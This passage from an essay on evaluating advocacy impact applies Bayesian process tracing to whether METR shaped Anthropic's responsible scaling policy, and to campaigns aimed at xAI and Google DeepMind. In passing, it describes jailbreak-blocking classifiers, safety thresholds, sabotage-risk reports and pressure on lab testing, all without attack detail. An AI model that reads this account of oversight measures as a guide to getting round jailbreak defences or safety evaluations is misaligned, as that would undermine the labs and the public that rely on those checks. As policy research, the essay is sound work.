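For the first row, 0.43 × 1.58 gives odds of 0.68, and 0.68 ÷ 1.68 is 40 percent. The increase from 30 percent is small because the change could easily have followed the request by coincidence. Had the lab changed its practice before the request arrived, the probability would have dropped to 5 percent rather than zero, because the nonprofit might have made the same request informally before putting it in writing.

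The staff member's statement adds little, because a polite employee might say the same about a request that changed nothing. The copied wording matters most. Finding it would strengthen the claim more than not finding it would weaken the claim, since a lab that acted on the request would often write its policy in its own words. If the lab refuses to show the draft, and would refuse whether or not the claim were true, the refusal isn't evidence either way and the figure stays at 52 percent.

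A result of 90 percent means that the evaluator is 90 percent confident in the claim, not that the request accounts for 90 percent of the change. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development, notes that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect.

Befani, D'Errico and colleagues argue in *Clearing the fog* (2016) that evaluators of policy influence should stop trying to measure net effects and instead establish whether a clearly defined process of change took place. This is a sensible way to study how a lab made a decision, but it can leave out what the lab would have done without the nonprofit's request. Managers might have read the request, found it persuasive and copied it into their policy while a large customer was about to demand the same tests. Each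 step from the request to the tests would have happened, but the lab would still have started the tests in 2026 without the nonprofit. An evaluator who wants to know what difference the request made therefore has to investigate both what the lab did and what demands it would have faced next.

### How the calculation goes wrong

Multiplying likelihood ratios in this way assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose five staff members say the request mattered. Multiplying by 1.6 five times would raise the probability from 40 to 88 percent. But if all five are repeating what a manager told them at one meeting, they provide little more evidence than one person would, and the figure should stay near 52 percent. Different kinds of evidence can also overlap. If a staff member credits the request only because they saw its wording in the draft, their statement adds nothing to the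 evidence from the draft, and the final figure is 84 percent instead of 90.

Evaluators can also fool themselves by choosing the likelihoods after seeing the evidence. Someone who has just found a copied sentence may put the chance of it appearing by coincidence at 0.01 instead of 0.05, which raises the result to 98 percent. A skeptic who thinks the phrase is common in the field might choose 0.20 and get 68 percent.

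A wide search causes a similar problem. Suppose the evaluator searches 20 documents, the draft and 19 unrelated ones, each with a 5 percent chance of matching the request by accident. Even if the claim is false, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will match. If the evaluator reports only that some document matched, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 and the final probability that the claim is true is 57 percent.

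Beach and Pedersen recommend specifying the tests before collecting data. Punton and Welle doubt this is always possible, because evaluators may not know in advance what to look for. When an unexpected document turns up, the evaluator could describe it to someone who knows the field but has no stake in the claim, and ask how likely such a document would be under each explanation.

The most serious error is to leave out a rival explanation. Oxfam GB's protocol gives copied campaign text in an official policy as an example of a "signature", evidence that points unequivocally to one cause. But a lab employee who was already drafting the policy might have shared the text with the nonprofit, which then used the same words in its request. Suppose this explanation initially accounted for 10 percentage points of the 70 percent chance that the claim was false, and that it makes matching wording 90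 percent likely. If the other evidence fits it no better than it fits the other rivals, the chance of a match when the claim is false rises from 5 to 17 percent, and the final probability that the claim is true falls from 90 to 72 percent. Comparing the dates of the earliest drafts on both sides could show who wrote the wording first.

### Contribution analysis and outcome harvesting

Evaluators of advocacy also use two looser methods, which process tracing can make stricter. In one of them, contribution analysis, the evaluator builds a reasoned case that a program was one of the causes of a change. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, describe the steps: state the causal question, develop a theory of how the advocacy would work along with rival explanations, gather the existing evidence, assemble a claim and the challenges to it, seek more evidence, and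 revise the claim. They add a step in which the organization uses the result to improve its work.

These steps resemble the first half of process tracing, but they lack a rule for deciding how much a particular document or interview should count. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, proposed contribution tracing to supply one. It gives evaluators explicit criteria for collecting evidence and measuring their confidence in a claim, which should make it harder to collect only evidence that supports the claim. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, likewise recommend starting with contribution analysis and then applying the process-tracing tests.

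In outcome harvesting, the evaluator lists things that have changed, works backward to ask how the organization may have contributed to each, and checks the answers with outsiders who know the events. This is useful when the organization's goals changed along the way, or when a lab did something nobody had planned for. But the list usually starts with people who know the organization's work and remember its successes, so failed campaigns may never appear on it. Process tracing can test each item on the list against rival explanations, but it can't correct for what the list leaves out. Oxfam (2022) combined all three methods in an evaluation of its influencing work in Africa.

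### Two traced campaigns

In a 2021 report for EBA, a Swedish government committee that studies foreign aid, evaluation researcher Barbara Befani credits Claire Hutchings of Oxfam with pioneering process tracing in development evaluation. One early use was to evaluate a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana.

Oxfam, a member of the coalition behind the campaign, published a report on Ghana's national health insurance scheme in March 2011. The country's insurance authority and the World Bank had claimed that the scheme covered two thirds of the population, but Oxfam said that fewer than a fifth of Ghanaians might be benefiting (Moszynski, 2011, *Oxfam warns countries not to copy Ghana’s “flawed” health insurance scheme*). In the Daily Post's *NHIA Position On OXFAM/ISODEC Report*, the authority called the research "a calculated effort to tarnish a home grown African initiative".

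Oxfam evaluated the campaign in January 2013. Punton and Welle later sorted some of the evidence into the four tests, under two claims.

One claim was that the campaign had made its member organizations better able to plan and work together. The members had done little notable joint advocacy for free care before the campaign's report came out, so the claim passed a hoop test. Two straws in the wind also supported it: members attended a briefing on the findings, and advocacy increased after publication. Punton and Welle judged that this evidence gave reasonable confidence in the claim.

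The other claim was that pressure from the campaign led the insurance authority to revise its method of counting active members. The smoking-gun evidence was a statement by Ghana's delegation at an international meeting in Geneva that the campaign's report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". Punton and Welle thought it highly unlikely that the delegates would say this if the report had not influenced them, particularly since the authority had at first dismissed the report. They judged that the statement gave high confidence in the claim, but warned evaluators not to insist on evidence this clear, because it is unusual.

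The statement is better evidence than ordinary thanks, because it came from people with a reason to deny the campaign's influence. There is still some doubt about whether the figures would have been corrected without the campaign. In its angry response, the authority had called one point "not at all a new discovery", so officials may have known of the problem and would have corrected the figures later. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline also carried a description of the campaign's report as useful input into the government's own assessment of coverage, which is a smaller role than prompting the revision. The campaign wanted free health care for all Ghanaians. A more accurate count of insured people might help achieve that, but it is a much smaller change.

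Oxfam had an interest in a favorable verdict because it was evaluating a campaign it had joined. Under its protocol, Oxfam selects projects for these reviews at random from those that are closing or sufficiently mature, which offers some protection by making it harder to evaluate only the successes.

IIED used the Bayesian version to study a Ugandan conservation network. According to IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda*, the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority agreed in October 2014 to raise the amount local communities receive from each mountain gorilla viewing permit from $5 to $10. The case was chosen because the network believed it had influenced the decision and considered the case an example of good practice, which is a less demanding basis for selection than Oxfam's random choice of cases.

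Befani, who advised on the evaluation, described it in IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017). The evaluators started with two simple hypotheses about whether the network had influenced the decision, and refined or rejected them as evidence came in. They soon found other causes. The price of a gorilla permit had just gone up, so communities were pressing hard for a larger share. One member of the network also belonged to the wildlife authority. The network's own research had worried the authority by linking illegal activity in the park to discontent over how the money was shared.

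According to IIED, the network appears to have accelerated and shaped the decision, which is a more modest claim than that it caused the decision. Befani said that confidence in some parts of the claim was not very high because the evaluators could not talk to people who might have given them stronger evidence, and that this lowered confidence in the whole claim. Evaluators of frontier labs will probably face the same difficulty, since the people who know why a lab changed its practice often can't discuss it.

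### Do the numbers add anything?

Critics can reasonably object that the calculation makes guesses look like measurements. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of houses, but nobody has counted, across thousands of labs, how often a draft happens to use the same words as a request. The 0.05 in the invented case is a judgment, and the "90 percent" comes from multiplying such judgments. A funder who sees only the final figure might trust it more than a paragraph containing the same reasoning.

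Befani replies that the numbers let others inspect and repeat each small step that led to a conclusion. An evaluator who writes that the evidence "strongly suggests" influence has also judged how likely that evidence would be if the organization had made no difference, but readers can't see or dispute that judgment. If the evaluator states the probability as 0.05, someone who knows how labs write policies can object that 0.20 is more realistic and work out how that changes the conclusion. However, repeating the calculation with a poor estimate will still give a poor answer.

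In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), Fairfield and Charman assigned likelihoods to six pieces of evidence about a 2005 tax reform in Chile. They checked the result by taking the evidence in a different order and tested how much it depended on their assumptions. They caution that researchers cannot specify such probabilities unambiguously. They think explicit calculation is most useful for finding exactly where scholars disagree and for training intuition.

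An evaluator can address both points by publishing every estimate and giving the result as a range. In the invented case, the same three pieces of evidence lead to 69 percent if the evaluator starts with a probability of 10 percent, and to 95 percent if the evaluator starts with 50. Telling a funder "probably, somewhere between 70 and 95 percent" is more honest than saying 90 percent. The range would have to be wider if people who know the lab disagree about how likely the copied wording was to appear by chance.

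## Did METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies change Anthropic?

METR could make one of the best-documented claims to have changed a frontier lab. In 2023, when it was a team called ARC Evals inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), it developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP). Anthropic became the first major lab to adopt one that September. In May 2025, Anthropic put in place the stricter safeguards it had promised. In February 2026, it dropped the policy's best-known commitment, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. An evaluator has to test separately whether the proposal led to the policy and whether the policy changed Anthropic's practice.

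### From proposal to policy

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommends that an RSP have five elements: limits (the test results that would make it unsafe to continue), protections (the safeguards the lab needs), evaluation (how the lab will catch warning signs early), response (being prepared to pause if the safeguards aren't in place) and accountability (ways for others to check that the lab keeps its commitments). METR credited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

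Karnofsky, who also helped pitch the idea, says RSPs were meant to get labs to build safeguards urgently, to try out rules that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

Anthropic said that ARC's work came before its own policy, although METR published its description on September 26, 2023, a week after Anthropic published the policy. In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic said it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" the framework Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In the announcement, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach". Dario Amodei told the summit at Bletchley Park that November that ARC had "initially suggested" such policies, according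 to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023).

These acknowledgments are weaker evidence than the Ghanaian delegation's statement, because Anthropic had no reason to deny ARC's influence. Thanking an independent evaluator may have made the policy look more credible. But they are stronger evidence than an ordinary thank-you. Anthropic credited someone else with the idea even though it wanted to be seen as a leader on safety. It also specified that the advice was about testing whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help.

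The main rival explanation is that Anthropic would have done something similar anyway. Six months before it published its RSP, it had already announced plans for most of what an RSP contains. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an outside organization evaluate its models.

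As a rough calculation, suppose an evaluator gives a 50 percent probability to the claim that Anthropic would have had no such policy by the end of 2023 without ARC's proposal. Suppose also that Anthropic had a 20 percent chance of announcing such plans in March if the claim is true, and a 60 percent chance if it is false. The announcement then lowers the probability of the claim to 25 percent. However, ARC may already have been talking to Anthropic by March, in which case the plans could have come from ARC. An evaluator who thought this likely might raise the 20 percent to 50, which would make the probability of the claim 45 percent. The dates of the first conversations between ARC and Anthropic would therefore be more useful than further acknowledgments.

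Work inside Anthropic also shaped the policy. Amodei said he spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it for three months, wrote several drafts from scratch and devised its system of safety levels. One of his co-founders spent half their time on it over the same period.

Those three months also help test whether the British government prompted the policy. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) reports that the technology secretary asked labs for their safety policies in September, before the Bletchley summit. If Amodei's three months led up to publication, Anthropic started drafting around June, so the request could not have prompted it to start. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the request, Anthropic praised the government for advocating such policies and then wrote that "this motivated" it to publish its own. In context, "this"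 seems to refer to Anthropic's belief that labs need such policies and its wish for others to adopt them. Governments may still have affected the timing and content. In version 1.0, Anthropic names British, European and American policy proposals as influences, and many of the policy's basic measures overlapped with the White House commitments Anthropic had made in July.

Reputation is harder to rule out as a motive. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, later acknowledged that the policy played some role in recruiting people who worried about safety, though this benefit wasn't necessarily a reason for adopting it. Even if Anthropic wanted a better reputation, it would still have needed a design for the policy, which it could have taken from ARC.

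| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals advised Anthropic while it wrote the policy | Hoop test for ARC's influence | Passes |
| Anthropic credits ARC with originating the idea | Between a straw in the wind and a smoking gun for ARC's influence | Passes |
| Version 1.0 contains METR's five elements | Hoop test for ARC's influence on the content | Passes, but METR published its list later |
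| Anthropic announced similar plans in March 2023 | Close to a smoking gun for Anthropic's own aims | Passes, unless the plans came from ARC |
| Amodei devised the safety levels | Straw in the wind for work inside Anthropic | Passes |
| Drafting began before September | The September request fails a hoop test as the trigger | Request ruled out as the trigger |
| The policy helped with recruitment | Straw in the wind for reputation as a motive | Passes |

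### From policy to practice

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels. ASL-2 mostly described what Anthropic already did. ASL-3 set stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights, for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. An evaluator looking for change should start with ASL-3, because counting the ASL-2 measures would mostly credit the policy with Anthropic's existing practice.

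There are early signs that staff took the policy seriously. Amodei said at Bletchley that teams such as security and red teaming (which attacks a company's own systems to find weaknesses) had greatly increased hiring for a reasonable chance of reaching ASL-3 in time. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found, according to its log of changes to the policy (2026), that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. A company that ignored its policy would probably not have noticed a three-day delay. Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work.

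The best evidence of a change in practice is Karnofsky's account from the day Anthropic released version 3.0. He believes that, for certain uses, Anthropic has made its models more robust against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden) than it would have without something very much like the RSP. Anthropic's main defense is a set of classifiers, separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, in this case for help with chemical and biological weapons.

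Karnofsky says researchers made the classifiers a priority largely because of the policy, but he considers the policy's role in coordinating work across departments just as important. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, but because of the policy they all knew that the company's leaders wanted this done, and the officer in charge of the policy met regularly with the departments involved.

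Anthropic also published a report in 2025 explaining why it thought its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky says that when staff consider weakening a safeguard, someone often points out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. If he is right, the policy has both caused changes and prevented some reversals.

He says the policy led to a concerted effort on security, above all on controls that make a model's weights harder to copy by limiting how much data can leave Anthropic's systems. He thinks it was good that Anthropic built up its ability to do security work, but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack.

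Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers, where it had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It activated ASL-3 the same month, and an evaluator who recorded only that Anthropic met its standard would miss that it had also narrowed the standard.

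Karnofsky's third observation is that a policy can distort the tests it depends on. If Anthropic had judged that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, the policy would have required either a pause or safeguards he thought the company could not achieve in time. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic judged unreasonably. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before replacing the policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

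When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it agreed with Karnofsky that the policy had led it to develop better classifiers, and wrote that ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost. It admitted that the thresholds had mostly failed to create agreement about risk. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. Karnofsky is more critical than the company. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth the energy Anthropic put into it, and he discusses the security priorities and the pressure on testing in more detail.

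### How far to trust Karnofsky

Karnofsky helped design RSPs, has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025 with the policy as his main focus, and led the work on version 3.0. These roles give him reasons to believe that RSPs matter. His agreement with Anthropic is not independent confirmation, because he helped make the policy the company was announcing.

Some of what he says goes against his earlier work. He takes responsibility for having emphasized the security of model weights, and says METR overestimated both the tests and governments' willingness to act in its original text. These admissions add less to his credibility than admitting mistakes usually does, because they also help justify the new version: a policy with serious flaws needs replacing. His admission about the pressure on testing helps justify it too, although that one is more awkward for his employer. His doubt about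 whether the jailbreak work was worthwhile is more persuasive, because it helps neither the old policy nor the new one.

He saw the ASL-3 work from inside, and his description is specific enough to check against meeting records, exemption requests and engineering plans. He did not work at Anthropic in 2023, however, so he can say what he and METR pitched but has less direct knowledge of why Anthropic accepted it.

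The rival explanation is that Anthropic would have built similar classifiers anyway as its models became more capable. Anthropic notes that some other companies now have comparable safeguards against biological misuse, and counts this as a success of its policy. It could equally mean that any lab with such models would want classifiers, with or without an RSP. Karnofsky would presumably reply that a few researchers might have wanted them, but that without a company-wide goal the result would have been weak.

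| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 | Hoop test for a change in practice | Passes |
| Karnofsky says the jailbreak defenses depended on the policy | Close to a smoking gun, if he is reliable | Passes, with one interested witness |
| Anthropic tracked its own compliance in 2024 | Hoop test for staff following the policy | Passes, on Anthropic's word |
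| Other companies built similar classifiers | Straw in the wind for the rival explanation | Passes, unless they copied Anthropic |
| Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the month it activated ASL-3 | Hoop test for Anthropic meeting the standard as first written | Doubtful |

Even if Karnofsky is right that the jailbreak defenses required "something very much like" the RSP, METR can't simply take credit for them, because Anthropic might have written a similar policy without METR. Take the earlier figure of 25 percent for the chance that Anthropic would have had no such policy without ARC, and suppose an evaluator is 80 percent confident that it would have had no such defenses without the policy. If these judgments are independent, the probability that the defenses depended on ARC's proposal in this way is 20 percent. The probability would be higher if ARC's ideas made the policy more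 demanding than Anthropic's own version would have been, which is plausible but undocumented.

METR's influence on the tests for autonomous abilities is easier to trace. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it had developed these tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. But it treated the specified tasks as placeholders, and by October 2024 it had replaced them in its latest evaluations.

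### Dropping the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The table compares the first and third versions using METR's five elements.

| Element | Version 1.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Abilities that would trigger ASL-3, with ASL-4 to follow | Redefined thresholds, including AI that doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Protections | ASL-3 safeguards before training or deploying such a model | ASL-3 safeguards stay, but stronger security becomes a recommendation for the whole industry |
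| Evaluation | Regular tests for warning signs during training | Risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models |
| Response | A commitment to pause training or delay deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Accountability | Board approval for changes to the policy | A public roadmap of safety goals, and outside review of some risk reports |

Anthropic had emphasized the commitment to pause. It printed the commitment in bold in version 1.0 of the policy and told the British government that it was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

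Anthropic's policy had always included an exception, however. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) trace how it grew. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. METR had also recommended an exception, but its version would have required a lab using it to tell its staff, board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

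Anthropic defends dropping the commitment by arguing that a pause by one company would let less careful companies take the lead and leave Anthropic unable to do safety research at the frontier. It also argues that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards planned for more capable models, citing the research organization RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Karnofsky adds that labs may be unable for a long time to show whether their models are safe or dangerous. He thinks a company that paused during that period would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

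Zvi Mowshowitz accepts some of this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that if Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, it was right to admit it in advance, but he objected that people had relied on those promises. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, who said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, conceded that he and others had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has only intentions, and that outsiders should treat its new "commitments" as such.

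Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they saw less of a loss than other critics did, and they valued the information in the roadmap and risk reports. They preferred that Anthropic change its promise openly rather than break it or argue its way around it. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and version 3.0 required outside review of a risk report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had redacted the report significantly. They also worry that other labs will weaken their promises without publishing more.

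METR's own reaction was mixed. Painter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the emphasis on public risk reports and roadmaps but feared that, without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### Version 3 in use

Anthropic has kept revising the policy, but none of the changes it describes for versions 3.1 to 3.3 restores the commitment to pause. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2, later that month, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on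 July 8.

Anthropic has acted on some of its new promises. It published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and METR has reviewed parts of its reports. Anthropic has also met some of its roadmap goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to find at least as many serious jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. In October, almost three months before the deadline, Anthropic judged that it had met this goal.

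Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree about why the old policy worked. Karnofsky thinks it worked mostly by making a goal public, so that missing it would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders. If so, the roadmap can work as well as the promise to pause did, and METR's idea of requiring a halt when safeguards are missing may have mattered less than it seemed. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to invest less in precautions now that it no longer has to stop without them. One goal that Anthropic set and graded itself is slight evidence for Karnofsky's view. A costly goal that conflicted with a product launch would be a much better test.

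A more important test came in November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated the day before, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

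Karnofsky thought that under the old policy, a model that crossed a similar threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, perhaps for years. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. The new determination fits his prediction that the company would find it easier to admit danger once doing so had milder consequences. But Anthropic's models may have improved so much that it could no longer deny the danger, and it risked legal penalties if it misled investors.

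Three weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week delay in training, although Anthropic had removed the commitment that might have required one. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may not meet that condition. The delay is still a reason for evaluators not to assume that only the written promise could make Anthropic stop.

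### What a reversal does to a finding of impact

An evaluator who reported in 2024 that METR had helped get Anthropic to commit to a pause would have been right, and version 3.0 doesn't change that. But the finding was of limited value, because the commitment lasted 29 months and never led to a pause. On the scale from "absent" to "observed repeatedly", pausing never got beyond "promised". The ASL-3 safeguards went further than that, and they remained in place after the revision.

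If Anthropic abandoned the promise as it approached the thresholds where keeping it would be expensive, the promise was probably never as binding as it looked, and an evaluator should lower any earlier estimate of the chance that it would have stopped a dangerous model. Karnofsky, who was leading work on the policy, began pushing to remove the promise in February 2025, a year before Anthropic announced the change. During that year, the public policy still presented it as a firm commitment.

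The evaluator should also ask what people did because they believed the promise. Some may have joined Anthropic, or stopped criticizing it, expecting it to halt if it had to. If the promise weakened outside pressure while it lasted, its net effect could have been smaller than the effect of the safeguards alone, or even negative. Nobody has measured this. But the prospect of having to pause may have helped get the classifiers built before Anthropic withdrew the promise, and that effect would be real even though Anthropic did not keep the promise.

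### Verdict on each link

ARC's proposal very likely shaped Anthropic's policy. Anthropic said so at the time and described ARC's contribution. It is much less clear that the policy's existence depended on ARC, because Anthropic had announced similar plans in March 2023. Early drafts and the dates of the first conversations could change that judgment in either direction.

The policy probably caused Anthropic to build stronger defenses against jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons than it would otherwise have had by 2025. The evidence for this comes mainly from Karnofsky and the company, so interviews with the engineers who had other priorities at the time would be valuable. The policy also changed Anthropic's security work, but even Karnofsky is uncertain whether it made the company safer overall. There is no good evidence that the commitment to pause ever stopped Anthropic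 from training or releasing a model.

METR can therefore claim a substantial contribution to Anthropic's policy and a smaller, less certain one to its safeguards. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic would have lacked those safeguards without METR, and no one has shown how much they reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

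## Have public pressure campaigns changed specific practices?

METR advised Anthropic in private, and Anthropic thanked it in print. Campaigners rarely get private access or public credit, and a lab under public criticism has reasons to deny that the criticism had any effect. Campaigners' claims of influence are easiest to test when they asked a lab, by a known date, for something outsiders can check. They made such requests to xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025, and to every lab at once in 2023.

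### xAI's overdue safety framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was one of sixteen companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to adopt policies for severe risks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported the following February that most of them, including xAI, had not done everything they promised. That month xAI published a draft framework and said it would finish it within three months, by May 10. It missed the date. The Midas Project pointed this out, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported it for TechCrunch on May 13. The campaign was asking for very little: xAI should publish the document it had said it would publish.

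In July, xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. The finished framework is dated August 20, 102 days after the deadline. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which covers the model's risks and safeguards, has the same date. Yet TIME wrote on August 29 that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online later than its date suggests. Archived copies of xAI's website could settle this and are worth checking for any timeline, because the date on a document may not be the date it became public.

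In the framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also meet a lenient limit on dishonesty, giving dishonest answers less than half the time on a test that compares what it says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. Much of the rest commits xAI to little. The company "may" publish its test results, and "may" shut down a system that would make a catastrophe much more likely.

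The framework also describes filters that screen conversations for help with biological and chemical weapons. This description is enough to code the filters as "documented", but it doesn't establish when or why xAI built them. xAI says it was helped to decide what to block by specialists from SecureBio, RAND and two other organizations, which are technical advisers rather than campaigners.

xAI did not explain why it finished the framework in August. It had promised the document before anyone complained, so the Midas Project could at most have affected the timing or the content. European law is a serious rival explanation for the timing. On July 31 xAI said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which commits signatories to having a safety framework, and the EU's rules for such models began to apply on August 2. The framework followed 18 days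 later, compared with 99 days after the TechCrunch story. Both gaps are consistent with a company that was simply slow, but the European date gave xAI a legal reason to stop being slow.

xAI has kept updating its framework. In the next version, dated December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect two days later. xAI (2026) put another version into effect on June 30. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so the fact that xAI still has one isn't evidence of The Midas Project's influence. The Midas Project can fairly claim to have drawn press attention to a missed deadline, but whether that led xAI to publish the framework any sooner is unknown.

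### A letter from 63 parliamentarians

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on March 25, 2025, and gave it to all free users within days, without publishing a safety report. On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card (similar to a system card) would follow at the production launch. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on April 9 that critics thought Google had broken promises to the US government and at an international summit.

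PauseAI UK's volunteers emailed their members of Parliament about the case, and on August 29 the group published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. About 60 parliamentarians had signed by then, and the total later reached 63. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told TIME that it was also concerned about other companies but had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

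The letter contained three requests:

| Request | What Google did afterward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it | Defined "external deployment" in April 2026 as any release outside Google | Met on paper |
| Publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models | Included no timetable in its April 2026 framework | Not met there |
| For each release, name the outside testers and say when they tested | Named some testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, with few dates | Partly met |

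PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* records that Google published a model card on April 16, added a mention of outside testers on April 28, and issued further technical reports by June. All of this happened before the campaign's letter, which limits the credit the campaign can take. Journalists have a better claim to credit for the model card, since it came a week after the Fortune story, but Doshi had already said on April 3 when it would appear.

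The letter does seem to have prompted one disclosure. In April, Google had not answered journalists who asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. When TIME asked about the letter in August, a spokesperson said that the institute had received the model, though only after its public release, and that Apollo Research and two other firms, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had received it too. It is hard to see why Google would have revealed this that week if parliamentarians hadn't been accusing it of secrecy. The statement is close to conclusive evidence that the letter had an effect, but only on whether Google disclosed tests that were already over. Google did not accept the accusation. It said it was fulfilling its commitments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

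Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, is a better test of whether practice changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates both the card and the model's release to November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, says that independent groups tested a similar, earlier version of the model, and that their findings informed the company's judgment about whether the model had reached dangerous levels of ability.

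The report identifies those who tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks only as "third party evaluator(s)". A complaint on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, was that outsiders could not verify who they were. Google had named some testers elsewhere. Its launch announcement said the UK institute had received early access, and in December Google DeepMind (2025) again listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of its models, including Gemini 3.

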